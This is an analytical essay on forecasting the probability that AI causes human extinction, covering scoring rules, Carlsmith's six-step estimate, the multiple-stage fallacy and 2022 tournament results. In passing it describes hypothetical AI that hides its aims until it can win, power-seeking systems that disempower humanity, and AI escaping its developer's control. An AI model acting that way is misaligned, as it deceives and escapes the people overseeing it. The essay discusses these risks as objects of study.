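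Forecasting contests usually give everyone the same questions. F and G would then have identical scores on every event with a probability of at least 1 percent, so luck on those events would cancel out. Only the rarer events would matter. The following arithmetic for this case isn't Narayanan and Kapoor's, but it uses their assumptions and the logarithmic score:

- On events with a true probability below 1 percent, F's penalty is lower than G's by 0.0025 on average.
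- The difference varies from event to event, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, mainly because G does better whenever one of these events happens.
- F has a 95 percent chance of leading after n such events if the average difference is 1.645 standard errors, so n = (1.645 × 0.05/0.0025)², or about 1,100.

Only one event in a hundred is this rare, so F and G need roughly 100,000 forecasts in total. The same method gives about 80,000 for the Brier score. These figures assume that the average difference follows a bell curve, which makes them somewhat too low. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 140,000 forecasts, 1,400 of them below 1 percent. That is hundreds of times fewer than a hundred million, and a contest that asked only about rare events could leave out the other 99 percent of the forecasts.

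Gross exaggeration shows up even sooner. Suppose someone gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If 1 percent was right every time, the probability of this result was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If one in a million was right every time, it was nearly 100 percent, so the result favours the lower forecast by about 20 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a better track record wouldn't help us choose between a forecaster who gives AI extinction 1 percent and another who gives it one in a million. But if the two differed that much on other rare events, their results on a few hundred shared questions would reveal the exaggeration.

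One practical obstacle is that the questions have to be unrelated, so questions about 300 banks in the same calm year would not work. Another is that smaller exaggerations take more data to detect. If G's lower limit were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, F and G would need about ten million shared forecasts, some 10,000 of them below 0.1 percent. Few people have ever made that many forecasts of rare events, but this shortage of data could be reduced.

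Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage exaggeration. The logarithmic rule penalizes a forecast that was far too low so heavily that they think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should choose one near the top. As they acknowledge in a footnote, a proper scoring rule actually rewards reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 percent should say 3.4 percent. That is far above the middle estimate, but coherence requires it, just as it required 70 percent from the person who was 70 percent confident that the chance of rain was 1. The answer does depend worryingly heavily on the highest estimate. If that estimate had a weight of one-tenth instead of one-third, and the other two shared the rest equally, the answer would be about 1 percent.

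### Whether skill at other rare events carries over

Even with the calculation corrected, a good record on rare events may not be evidence of accuracy about AI extinction. F could beat G on a thousand questions about floods, bank failures and volcanic eruptions and still be badly wrong about machines that nobody has built. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe biases that would affect only AI forecasts. People who think AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Stating a high p(doom) can also be a way to show commitment to AI safety.

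Rare disasters caused by AI would provide a more relevant record. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast the harm that AI will do. The questions range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the probability of the last below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. Harford points out that we can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones.

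Even plentiful data on small disasters may not tell us much about the probability of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal gives the example of a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which found that the probability of an attack fell in a regular way as the number of deaths rose. Extending this pattern to the whole of humanity gives terrorism a 3 in a billion chance of causing extinction in the next 50 years. But titotal advises against taking the figure seriously, because the death tolls in the data span a factor of about a thousand, and extinction would require a toll about ten million times larger than the top of that range. If the trend line curved very slightly downwards, the probability could be a thousand times smaller. The slope of the line also changed considerably during the 50 years.

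There are far fewer deaths from AI to count, and the systems that worry people don't exist yet. A forecaster who did well at predicting AI accidents that killed a thousand people would have earned some trust about accidents that kill ten thousand. To trust the same forecaster about extinction, we would need a reason to think that small and large AI disasters have the same causes. Physics gives astronomers a reason to treat small and large asteroids alike. But an AI system that hid its aims until it could win might cause no small disasters at all.

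### Scoring forecasters against one another

*Reciprocal scoring* avoids the long wait for an outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. For example, organisers can split forecasters into two groups and score each person by how close they come to the other group's median. If careful study leads people towards the right answer, then the right answer is the best guess about what other careful people will say. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring when researchers tested it on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies.

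The method assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions in the case of AI. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others, which suggests there was little evidence that could bring them to agree. The organisers have also published the median forecasts, so anyone who takes part in a similar tournament can start from those.

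Suppose the published median for AI extinction is 3 percent, and one forecaster finds an excellent argument for 0.1 percent. If she doubts that the other group will think of it, she will score better by saying 3 percent. A group whose members all make the same mistake would get perfect scores. The Covid-19 results are encouraging for questions on which careful people tend to reach similar answers, but it is unclear whether AI extinction is one of them.

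### What each year of survival shows

A single year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence, but the years add up. Suppose Marta gives an AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance every year and Niels gives it 1 percent. After five years without one, the likelihood ratio in Niels's favour is

0.99⁵ / 0.90⁵ = 0.951 / 0.590 = 1.6

Someone who had trusted them equally would now give Niels 62 percent of the weight. The evidence would favour him by 20 to 1 after 32 such years. Distinguishing a risk of 1 percent a year from one of 0.1 percent by the same standard would take about 330 years.

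Hubinger's forecast is even harder to test. If humanity is still here after ten years, that will favour someone who was certain of survival over someone who gave extinction a 10 percent chance by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. These ratios assume that the danger is the same each year. If Marta had put nearly all of it in the years after some future advance in AI, humanity's survival before that advance would hardly count against her. Philosophers also disagree about whether survivors may count their survival as evidence about extinction, given that they couldn't have observed the alternative.

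### Alexander's defence of stating a number

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten before Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, defends probabilities for unique events. He argues that everyone accepts statements like "people probably won't land on Mars before 2050", and that a percentage is a clearer way to say the same thing. "Unlikely" covers both a 5 percent chance and a 25 percent chance, but a space agency might plan differently for each.

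Alexander also denies that giving a number amounts to claiming knowledge. Someone who knows a coin is fair should give heads a 50 percent chance, and so should someone who suspects the coin is biased but doesn't know which way. The same is true for someone who knows nothing about a process except that it has two possible results with arbitrary labels. The number describes the balance between the possibilities, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask. Alexander accepts that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about rain, but he thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

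This is a good answer to people who think such numbers are meaningless. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with it, and their argument is about the evidence behind the number, which can matter a great deal to a government. If the fair coin lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 50 percent. If the other coin lands heads, and every degree of bias was equally likely beforehand, the probability rises to 67 percent. A government that knows its estimate is like the one for the other coin has more reason to pay for research before doing anything irreversible.

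Alexander explains what makes a forecast good by imagining that Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives a president's impeachment a 17 percent chance. He says that number is special because the team is well calibrated, other good forecasters would independently come up with a similar number, and the number moves sensibly with the news. Businesses that relied on such numbers would also do better than businesses that guessed. For AI extinction, nobody has shown that forecasters are well calibrated or that businesses would do better by relying on their numbers, and good forecasters plainly do not come up with similar numbers.

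A survey that titotal quotes suggests that some people barely have a stable number to report. When researchers asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two medians must be wildly wrong. We can't tell how much of the drop came from the examples and how much from the new format, and experts might give steadier answers.

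The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who goes further and says that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". This suggests that they reveal little about the world. The disagreement shows that many of the forecasters must be far from whatever the evidence supports, but some may still be close to it. In the earlier example, A could have had good reasons for saying 30 percent even though B said 2 and C said 60.

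Defenders of such forecasts add that stating numbers makes people easier to hold to account. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserves less trust about where it is heading. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of how well someone will forecast later ones. Such evidence helps in assessing estimates of one part of p(doom), the chance that very powerful AI arrives by some date, but helps much less with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe.

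Checking whether someone's stated probabilities are consistent can also expose a mistake before anything happens. Suppose Kofi gives human extinction from AI a chance of one in a million. He says he would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI system escaped its developer's control for a month, and he gives such an escape a 1 percent chance. These figures imply a risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times what he said. If he had only called extinction "extremely unlikely", nobody could have caught the inconsistency.

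### Who has to justify their number

Kofi's mistake was to give too low a probability. If probabilities of AI extinction are unreliable, low ones are unreliable too, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and the reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident of that when forecasts in this area are so poor.

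Narayanan and Kapoor had dealt with part of this in a footnote. They accept that forecasters might underestimate the risk, though they find the reasons for thinking so less persuasive. But they think the people using high estimates to argue for restrictions on freedom have to justify those estimates and answer suspicions of bias. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to argue for restrictions. In May 2026 they argued similarly, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated harm, and an even stronger one if something less restrictive would work.

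This answer concerns what governments may do, and people can accept it without thinking that a low estimate is better supported than a high one. It also doesn't remove the need to judge the risk. Suppose a restriction would cost $100 billion, and a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. The restriction is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is assuming a smaller reduction, even if it doesn't say so. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because nobody knows the costs and benefits either, and because counting all future generations can make the loss so large that even a tiny probability justifies anything.

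Even a reliable p(doom) wouldn't be enough for this calculation, which requires knowing how much the restriction would change the risk. Another reader of the 2024 essay compared AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and then consider how much deflection would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product people want. A forecaster who says 10 percent has to assume something about what companies and governments will do. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk also depends on such assumptions, and it compares two futures that nobody has a tested way to forecast.

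An article in Lawfare draws the opposite conclusion about the burden of proof. Governments often regulate other hazards they can't fully quantify, and many writers on regulation accept precautions against a new technology that carries a real risk of catastrophe. One way to choose under such uncertainty is *maximin*, picking the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. If the worst result of a restriction is slower economic growth and the worst result of doing nothing is extinction, maximin favours the restriction.

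Maximin, which seems to do without probabilities, still requires someone to decide which disasters are likely enough to count. Without that judgement, it would require expensive defences against an alien invasion. Maximin also gives no clear answer if both policies could end in catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor think they could. They worry that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would leave the world dependent on a single line of defence, which might fail.

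Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or small, and in their 2025 Knight Institute essay they suggest several, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on AI risks. A government could adopt these without settling on a probability. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend cautiously promoting competition, for example by letting companies release models that anyone can download and run, and they admit that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely such an AI is and how likely it is to get out of control.

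## How to criticize a particular p(doom) figure

Narayanan and Kapoor object to all estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. Someone who thinks Hubinger's figure of over 10 percent is too high, or another person's 0.4 percent is too low, needs an objection to that particular figure. There is no outcome to check the figure against, but most of the checks in the audit of A's forecast didn't need one. A critic can ask what event the figure is about, whether it fits the person's other statements, how the person arrived at it, what it implies about the next few years, and how firmly the person holds it.

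### Which event, by when, and on what condition

Published p(doom) figures cover different periods. Hubinger's is for AI killing all humans within the next decade, according to the post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for extinction covers three decades, according to Royle's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026). When a US senator asked Elon Musk in March 2025 how real the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity was, Musk said 20 percent, maybe 10, within 5 to 10 years, according to *AI Industry Leaders*, a list of quotations from the campaign group ControlAI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction caused by AI by 2100 a probability of 0.38 percent, and the median expert gave it 3 percent, as titotal reports.

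If the risk were the same every year, these figures would imply the following probabilities over ten years:

| Forecaster | Stated figure | Period | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2025 | 10 to 20 percent | 5 to 10 years | 10 to 36 percent |
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10 percent | 10 years | over 10 percent |
| Hinton | 10 to 20 percent | 30 years | 3.5 to 7 percent |
| Experts, 2022 | 3 percent | to 2100 | 0.4 percent |
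| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38 percent | to 2100 | 0.05 percent |

If the risk were constant over time, Hubinger's figure would be above the top of Hinton's range, even though it seems to be at the bottom. But the risk probably isn't constant. A critic would have to ask Hinton whether he thinks most of the danger will come in the first ten years, because if he does, the two may agree.

Other statements can't go in the table. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that it will go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He named no date, and because the two numbers add up to 100 percent, they leave no probability for outcomes in between. His best reply is that an interviewer had asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated, and that a rough answer on stage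 isn't meant as a forecast. That is fair, but it also means his 25 percent doesn't show that he is more worried than Hinton.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He gave no number, so this could mean 2 percent or 30. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also quotes him as expecting humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. Because this claim is conditional, it doesn't imply a high p(doom). Someone could give that loss of control an 80 percent chance but think there is only a 10 percent chance of anyone building superintelligence that way, which would make the overall risk from this route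 8 percent.

Two people who give the same probability for the same event may be assuming different things about how the world will respond. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes people who think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. Suppose one person of each kind says 40 percent. If governments made a serious effort to prevent the catastrophe, the first might lower their estimate only to 35 percent, and the second to 5 percent. A critic should therefore argue with the first about engineering and with the second about politics.

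### Whether the figure fits the person's other statements

Musk's 20 percent is a good test case because it can be compared with his many other statements. ControlAI's list quotes him as saying in January 2026 that he was confident AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. In February he added that it would be foolish to assume there is any way to keep control of something vastly more intelligent than humans. If "confident" means 90 percent, he should think the probability that humanity loses control is close to 90 percent.

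These statements are consistent with a 20 percent chance of annihilation only if an AI that nobody controls would have about a 22 percent chance of destroying humanity (0.2/0.9 = 0.22). His figure therefore relies on the claim that uncontrolled AI would probably leave people alive, and a critic can ask him to defend that claim. Musk could reply that he does believe it, since in February 2025 he gave a good outcome an 80 percent chance. He may also have changed his mind between 2025 and 2026. If p(doom) includes a permanent loss of control, as it does for many people, his figure should be nearer 90 percent than 20.

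### Carlsmith's six steps

Most people who state a p(doom) don't show how they got it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By this he means an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures, which people could survive. He split the path to it into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

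| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 21 percent |
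| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent |
| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

He rounded the result to 5 percent and said he would probably add a point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit all six steps.

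Critics can dispute specific steps. Someone who thinks that ordinary testing would expose most dangerous systems could halve the third probability, which would halve the total to 2.6 percent. Arguing about the last step is hardly worthwhile, because raising its probability to 100 percent would only bring the total to 5.4 percent.

Small disagreements at every step add up, however:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Result |
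|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More optimistic | 50 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 93 | 0.7 percent |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 percent |
| More pessimistic | 80 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 97 | 20 percent |

Neither alternative differs from Carlsmith's estimates by more than 20 percentage points at any step. So two people who say 5 and 20 percent may expect much the same future, and comparing their totals won't show where they disagree. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, his result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

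Carlsmith also rewrote the argument in three steps and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. Their product is 4.55 percent, which he again rounded to 5. But any future that satisfies all six steps of the longer argument also satisfies these three, so the shorter argument can't be less likely than the longer one, which came to 5.14 percent. His numbers are therefore slightly incoherent, and raising the 20 percent to 23 would fix them. Carlsmith could reply that he described small differences as noise, which is a good answer for a gap of half a point. Most forecasters have never given enough detail for anyone to find such a gap.

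In May 2022 Carlsmith announced that his estimate had risen to over 10 percent. Faster AI progress can't be the only reason. Even if the first step had become certain, the total would have been only 7.9 percent, or 9.9 with the extra two points, so he must have become more pessimistic about something else. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a contest essay that builds on his six steps, notes that he doesn't seem to have published new numbers for each step. A critic can fairly say that the revised figure has less published support than the one it replaced.

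By late 2025 Carlsmith was calling the probability "double-digit". He gives part of the reason in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had spent much of the year working out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligent AI safe, which made him more pessimistic. In 2021 he wrote that the specific numbers weren't his main point. That remark defends the general concern, but readers still have to guess which steps in his argument changed to make him say 10 percent instead of 5.

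### The objection to multiplying stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver gave Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and six halves multiplied together make 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had got through four of the stages. On Silver's reasoning his chance of passing the other two was 25 percent, but prediction markets had it at 75 percent, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*.

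Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy and recommends that nobody use it. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes the three problems he sees:

- People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the early stages have already happened, so they give the later stages probabilities that are too low.
- There may be ways to reach the outcome that skip some of the stages.
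- People avoid probabilities near 100 percent, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing more stages.

The first problem is the hardest to notice. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and everything depends on whether advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each step has a 90 percent chance, and if it isn't, each has 10. Someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely gives each step 50 percent on its own, and may multiply these to get 25 percent. But the correct answer is

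½ × (0.9 × 0.9) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41

If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step then has an 82 percent chance instead of 50.

Carlsmith knew about the objection. He used conditional probabilities, acknowledged that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps fully, and wrote the three-step version partly to check whether the number of steps affected his answer. He pointed out that people who forecast the conclusion directly may forget how many things have to happen first. Kaufman adds that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of customers who complete each stage of a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the final share. As titotal notes, anyone who ignored the stages of a nomination would have overrated earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain.

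There is a little evidence about how much the method matters for AI. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports a survey that asked 42 people for the probabilities of steps like Carlsmith's and of the catastrophe itself, in both cases assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. The average answers for the steps multiplied to 18.7 percent, and the average direct answer was 23.2 percent. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent. Multiplying therefore lowered the result by only about a fifth to a quarter. But the same people answered both kinds of question and may have tried to make their answers match, and they came from communities already interested in AI risk.

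The essay also argues that most people overestimate the risk because they ignore their uncertainty about each step. A catastrophe is very unlikely if any one of its steps is, so the world has many ways to be safe and few ways to be very dangerous. Take the two steps again, but suppose that each independently has either a 10 or a 90 percent chance, with both equally likely. The possible risks are then 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Three are below 10 percent, but the average of all four is 25 percent, which is the probability a coherent person should state. The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world can therefore be true without being an objection to an estimate of 25 percent. It is a good reason to fund research into which world we live in.

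High figures can come from the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* makes this point about arguments that list many ways for something to happen. If someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 40 percent. Listing everything that has to go right for humanity to survive has a similar effect. With six such conditions at 80 percent each, the chance of survival is only 26 percent. Anyone who uses Yudkowsky's objection against low figures should also check high ones for this mistake.

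### What a figure implies about the next few years

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the people in the 2022 tournament also answered questions with earlier deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, has checked 38 of the 172 questions, and gives the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of them concerned AI progress, which was faster than most participants expected:

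| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent | 2.3 to 1 |
| Result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2 percent | 25 percent | 3.5 to 1 |
| Result on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent | 3.7 to 1 |

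If the four events were unrelated, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they are closely related, since a single surprise about the speed of AI progress could explain all four. If it does, the ratio is closer to 3 or 4 to 1. That still counts against the superforecasters, who also gave the lower probability of extinction.

However, this mainly tests something like Carlsmith's first step, whether very capable AI will exist. If the superforecasters became certain that it will, their estimate would rise from 0.38 percent to the experts' 3 percent only if they had originally given such AI less than a 13 percent chance of existing by 2100. If they had given it 50 percent, their estimate would only double, to 0.76 percent. The rest of the disagreement must be about what happens once powerful AI exists, and a mathematics score provides very little evidence about that.

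The experts did less well on the other questions. Both they and the superforecasters expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

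The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of the long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. So we can't support either 0.38 or 3 percent by saying that the more accurate participants believed it. With only 38 questions, many of them about related trends, the comparison could easily have missed a weak relationship. The next large group of questions has a deadline in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, and a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

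*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has a similar limitation. It describes AI progress month by month, then splits into an ending where AI wipes out humanity and one where humans keep control. Anyone can check the shared part against events, and accurate predictions there would support its forecast of how quickly AI improves. They couldn't favour either ending, because both come after the same predictions.

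Some intermediate events would give us more evidence. If AI systems seeking power caused a trillion dollars of damage, and Carlsmith's first three steps had also come true, his numbers would imply a 38 percent chance of catastrophe, up from 5 percent. He gave about a 14 percent chance of getting that far by 2070. A person who gives AI catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance should say what they would believe after such a disaster. If they would still say 0.1 percent, they need to explain why the disaster wouldn't change their estimate.

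### How firmly someone holds the figure

Two people can both say 10 percent but differ greatly in how much they would stake on that exact number. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish three things people can mean by confidence in a probability: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information is likely to change the estimate.

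Carlsmith told his readers a good deal about all three. His evidence was mostly argument, with little direct data. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. It also more than doubled within about a year of publication, so it was clearly open to change. Critics can call the 5 percent figure tentative, but Carlsmith had already acknowledged that.

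One large revision doesn't show that a p(doom) figure is incoherent. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* raises its author's estimate from the 3.38 percent published just over a year earlier. Coherence limits only how often people should expect to make such a change. Someone at 3.38 percent could coherently give at most a 19 percent chance to ever reaching 17.42 percent, because a larger chance would have required a higher starting estimate (0.19 × 17.42 is about 3.3). The two decimal places are a better target for criticism, since nobody whose estimate can move by 14 points in a year knows it to a hundredth of a point.

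Sometimes a figure only expresses ignorance, and not knowing much about an event is no reason to think it fairly likely. Axios observes that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. titotal illustrates the mistake with an imaginary man named Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that it won't, so he says 5 percent. Scientists put the chance at about 1 in 14,000.

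Someone whose p(doom) from AI is 10 percent could reply that Ed could have looked up Yellowstone's geological record, while there is no comparable record of what happens when a species builds something more intelligent than itself. They could also name the particular things that worry them, as Carlsmith does. The second reply is better, because the first only explains why the evidence is poor.

Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle that the probability of extinction was "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing. This is honest, but almost everyone in the dispute could agree with it, whether they put the probability at one in a billion or 99 percent. She might have conveyed more by giving a wide range and saying what information would narrow it.

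### Criticisms that fail by themselves

The fact that AI has not yet caused human extinction doesn't count against Hubinger's figure, because he would expect that. He said that the risk from existing models was low, according to GDN Online, and he is worried about systems that might soon improve themselves. Survival does count against someone who predicted extinction by a date that has passed, in proportion to the probability they gave it.

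Disagreement is a reason to doubt a particular p(doom) figure only if the people who disagree are well informed and talking about the same event. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, has called doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Their disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. Agreement can also be misleading. titotal warns that when one prominent person says 5 percent, others may settle near it out of deference, and the number then looks like a consensus.

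*The person has a motive.* Hubinger works for Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public when he posted his figure. Axios reports that many people saw the post as either a public relations blunder or marketing. An employee with shares might exaggerate AI's power to attract investors or play down its dangers to avoid regulation, so a critic who appeals to motives can explain away any figure.

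Carlsmith has acknowledged that his incentives could be distorted because he planned to accept Anthropic shares and already owned shares in other AI-related companies. In 2021 he had also noted that most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. But he published his 5 percent estimate, its increase to over 10 percent, and the reasons for his concern before he joined Anthropic. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sensibly marks the estimates of people who lead or co-founded AI companies, but adds that this isn't an accusation of dishonesty. A critic can examine the reasons for an estimate when they are available, so motives matter most when someone gives only a number and readers have to rely on that person's judgment.

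### Hubinger's 10 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38

Critics tend to scrutinize a figure more closely when they dislike it, so it helps to ask the same questions about high and low figures.

Both figures are about extinction and have a deadline, which makes them better specified than most. But Hubinger's "over 10 percent" has no upper limit. Someone who believed 11 percent and someone who believed 60 percent could both have written it, and a scoring rule can't distinguish between them. The superforecasters' figure is precise, but it dates from 2022, before most of the AI progress that surprised them.

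Coherence is hard to check in both cases. Hubinger's post gave no separate probabilities for superintelligence and for what would follow it. The tournament's 0.38 percent is a median, and medians can break the rules of probability even when each person's own forecasts obey them. Suppose three people forecast an election between three parties, and each gives a different party an 80 percent chance of winning and the other two 10 percent each. The median for every party is 10 percent, so the medians add up to 30 percent instead of 100. A critic who finds two of the tournament's medians inconsistent therefore hasn't necessarily found an inconsistent forecaster.

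Hubinger's figure is more open to criticism for how it was derived. GDN Online notes that he didn't spell out how AI would wipe people out. He could refer critics to arguments like Carlsmith's, and he commented on an earlier version of that paper. But Carlsmith's steps lead to humanity losing power by 2070, while Hubinger's figure is for everyone being dead by about 2036. He would also have to estimate the probability that AI systems in control would kill everyone, and explain why so much of the risk comes so early. The superforecasters' figure has a different problem. It is a median, so no single argument supports it. People may have arrived at similar numbers for incompatible reasons, some expecting no powerful AI this century and others expecting it to be easy to control. Recent progress is evidence against the first view but has little bearing on the second.

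The near-term evidence is worse for the superforecasters, who gave the actual outcomes of the four AI questions an average probability of only 9.7 percent. Their best reply is that they misjudged how fast AI would improve, not whether it would kill anyone. This is a reasonable defence of a low figure, but it doesn't explain why they should keep the same one. Hubinger's figure implies little about the next few years unless he says when he expects AI to start improving itself. If he expected it by 2029 and it hadn't happened by 2032, he would have to lower his number or explain why the danger had only been postponed.

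Hubinger said his personal estimate was over 10 percent, but not how far new research might change it. Most of the tournament's participants kept their views, perhaps for good reasons, but the stability of the low figure isn't evidence for it if its holders would have kept it even after hearing a good argument against it.

It is most useful to ask both sides for two probabilities, one for superintelligence arriving within, say, ten years and one for extinction if it does. Suppose Hubinger answered 50 percent and 20 percent, while a superforecaster answered 5 percent and 1 percent. Multiplying each pair gives totals of 10 percent and 0.05 percent, a 200-fold difference. A factor of 10 would come from their disagreement about how soon superintelligence arrives, and the next few years would produce plenty of evidence on that. The remaining factor of 20 would come from their disagreement about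 what superintelligence does, which they would have to argue about mostly without any outcomes as evidence.
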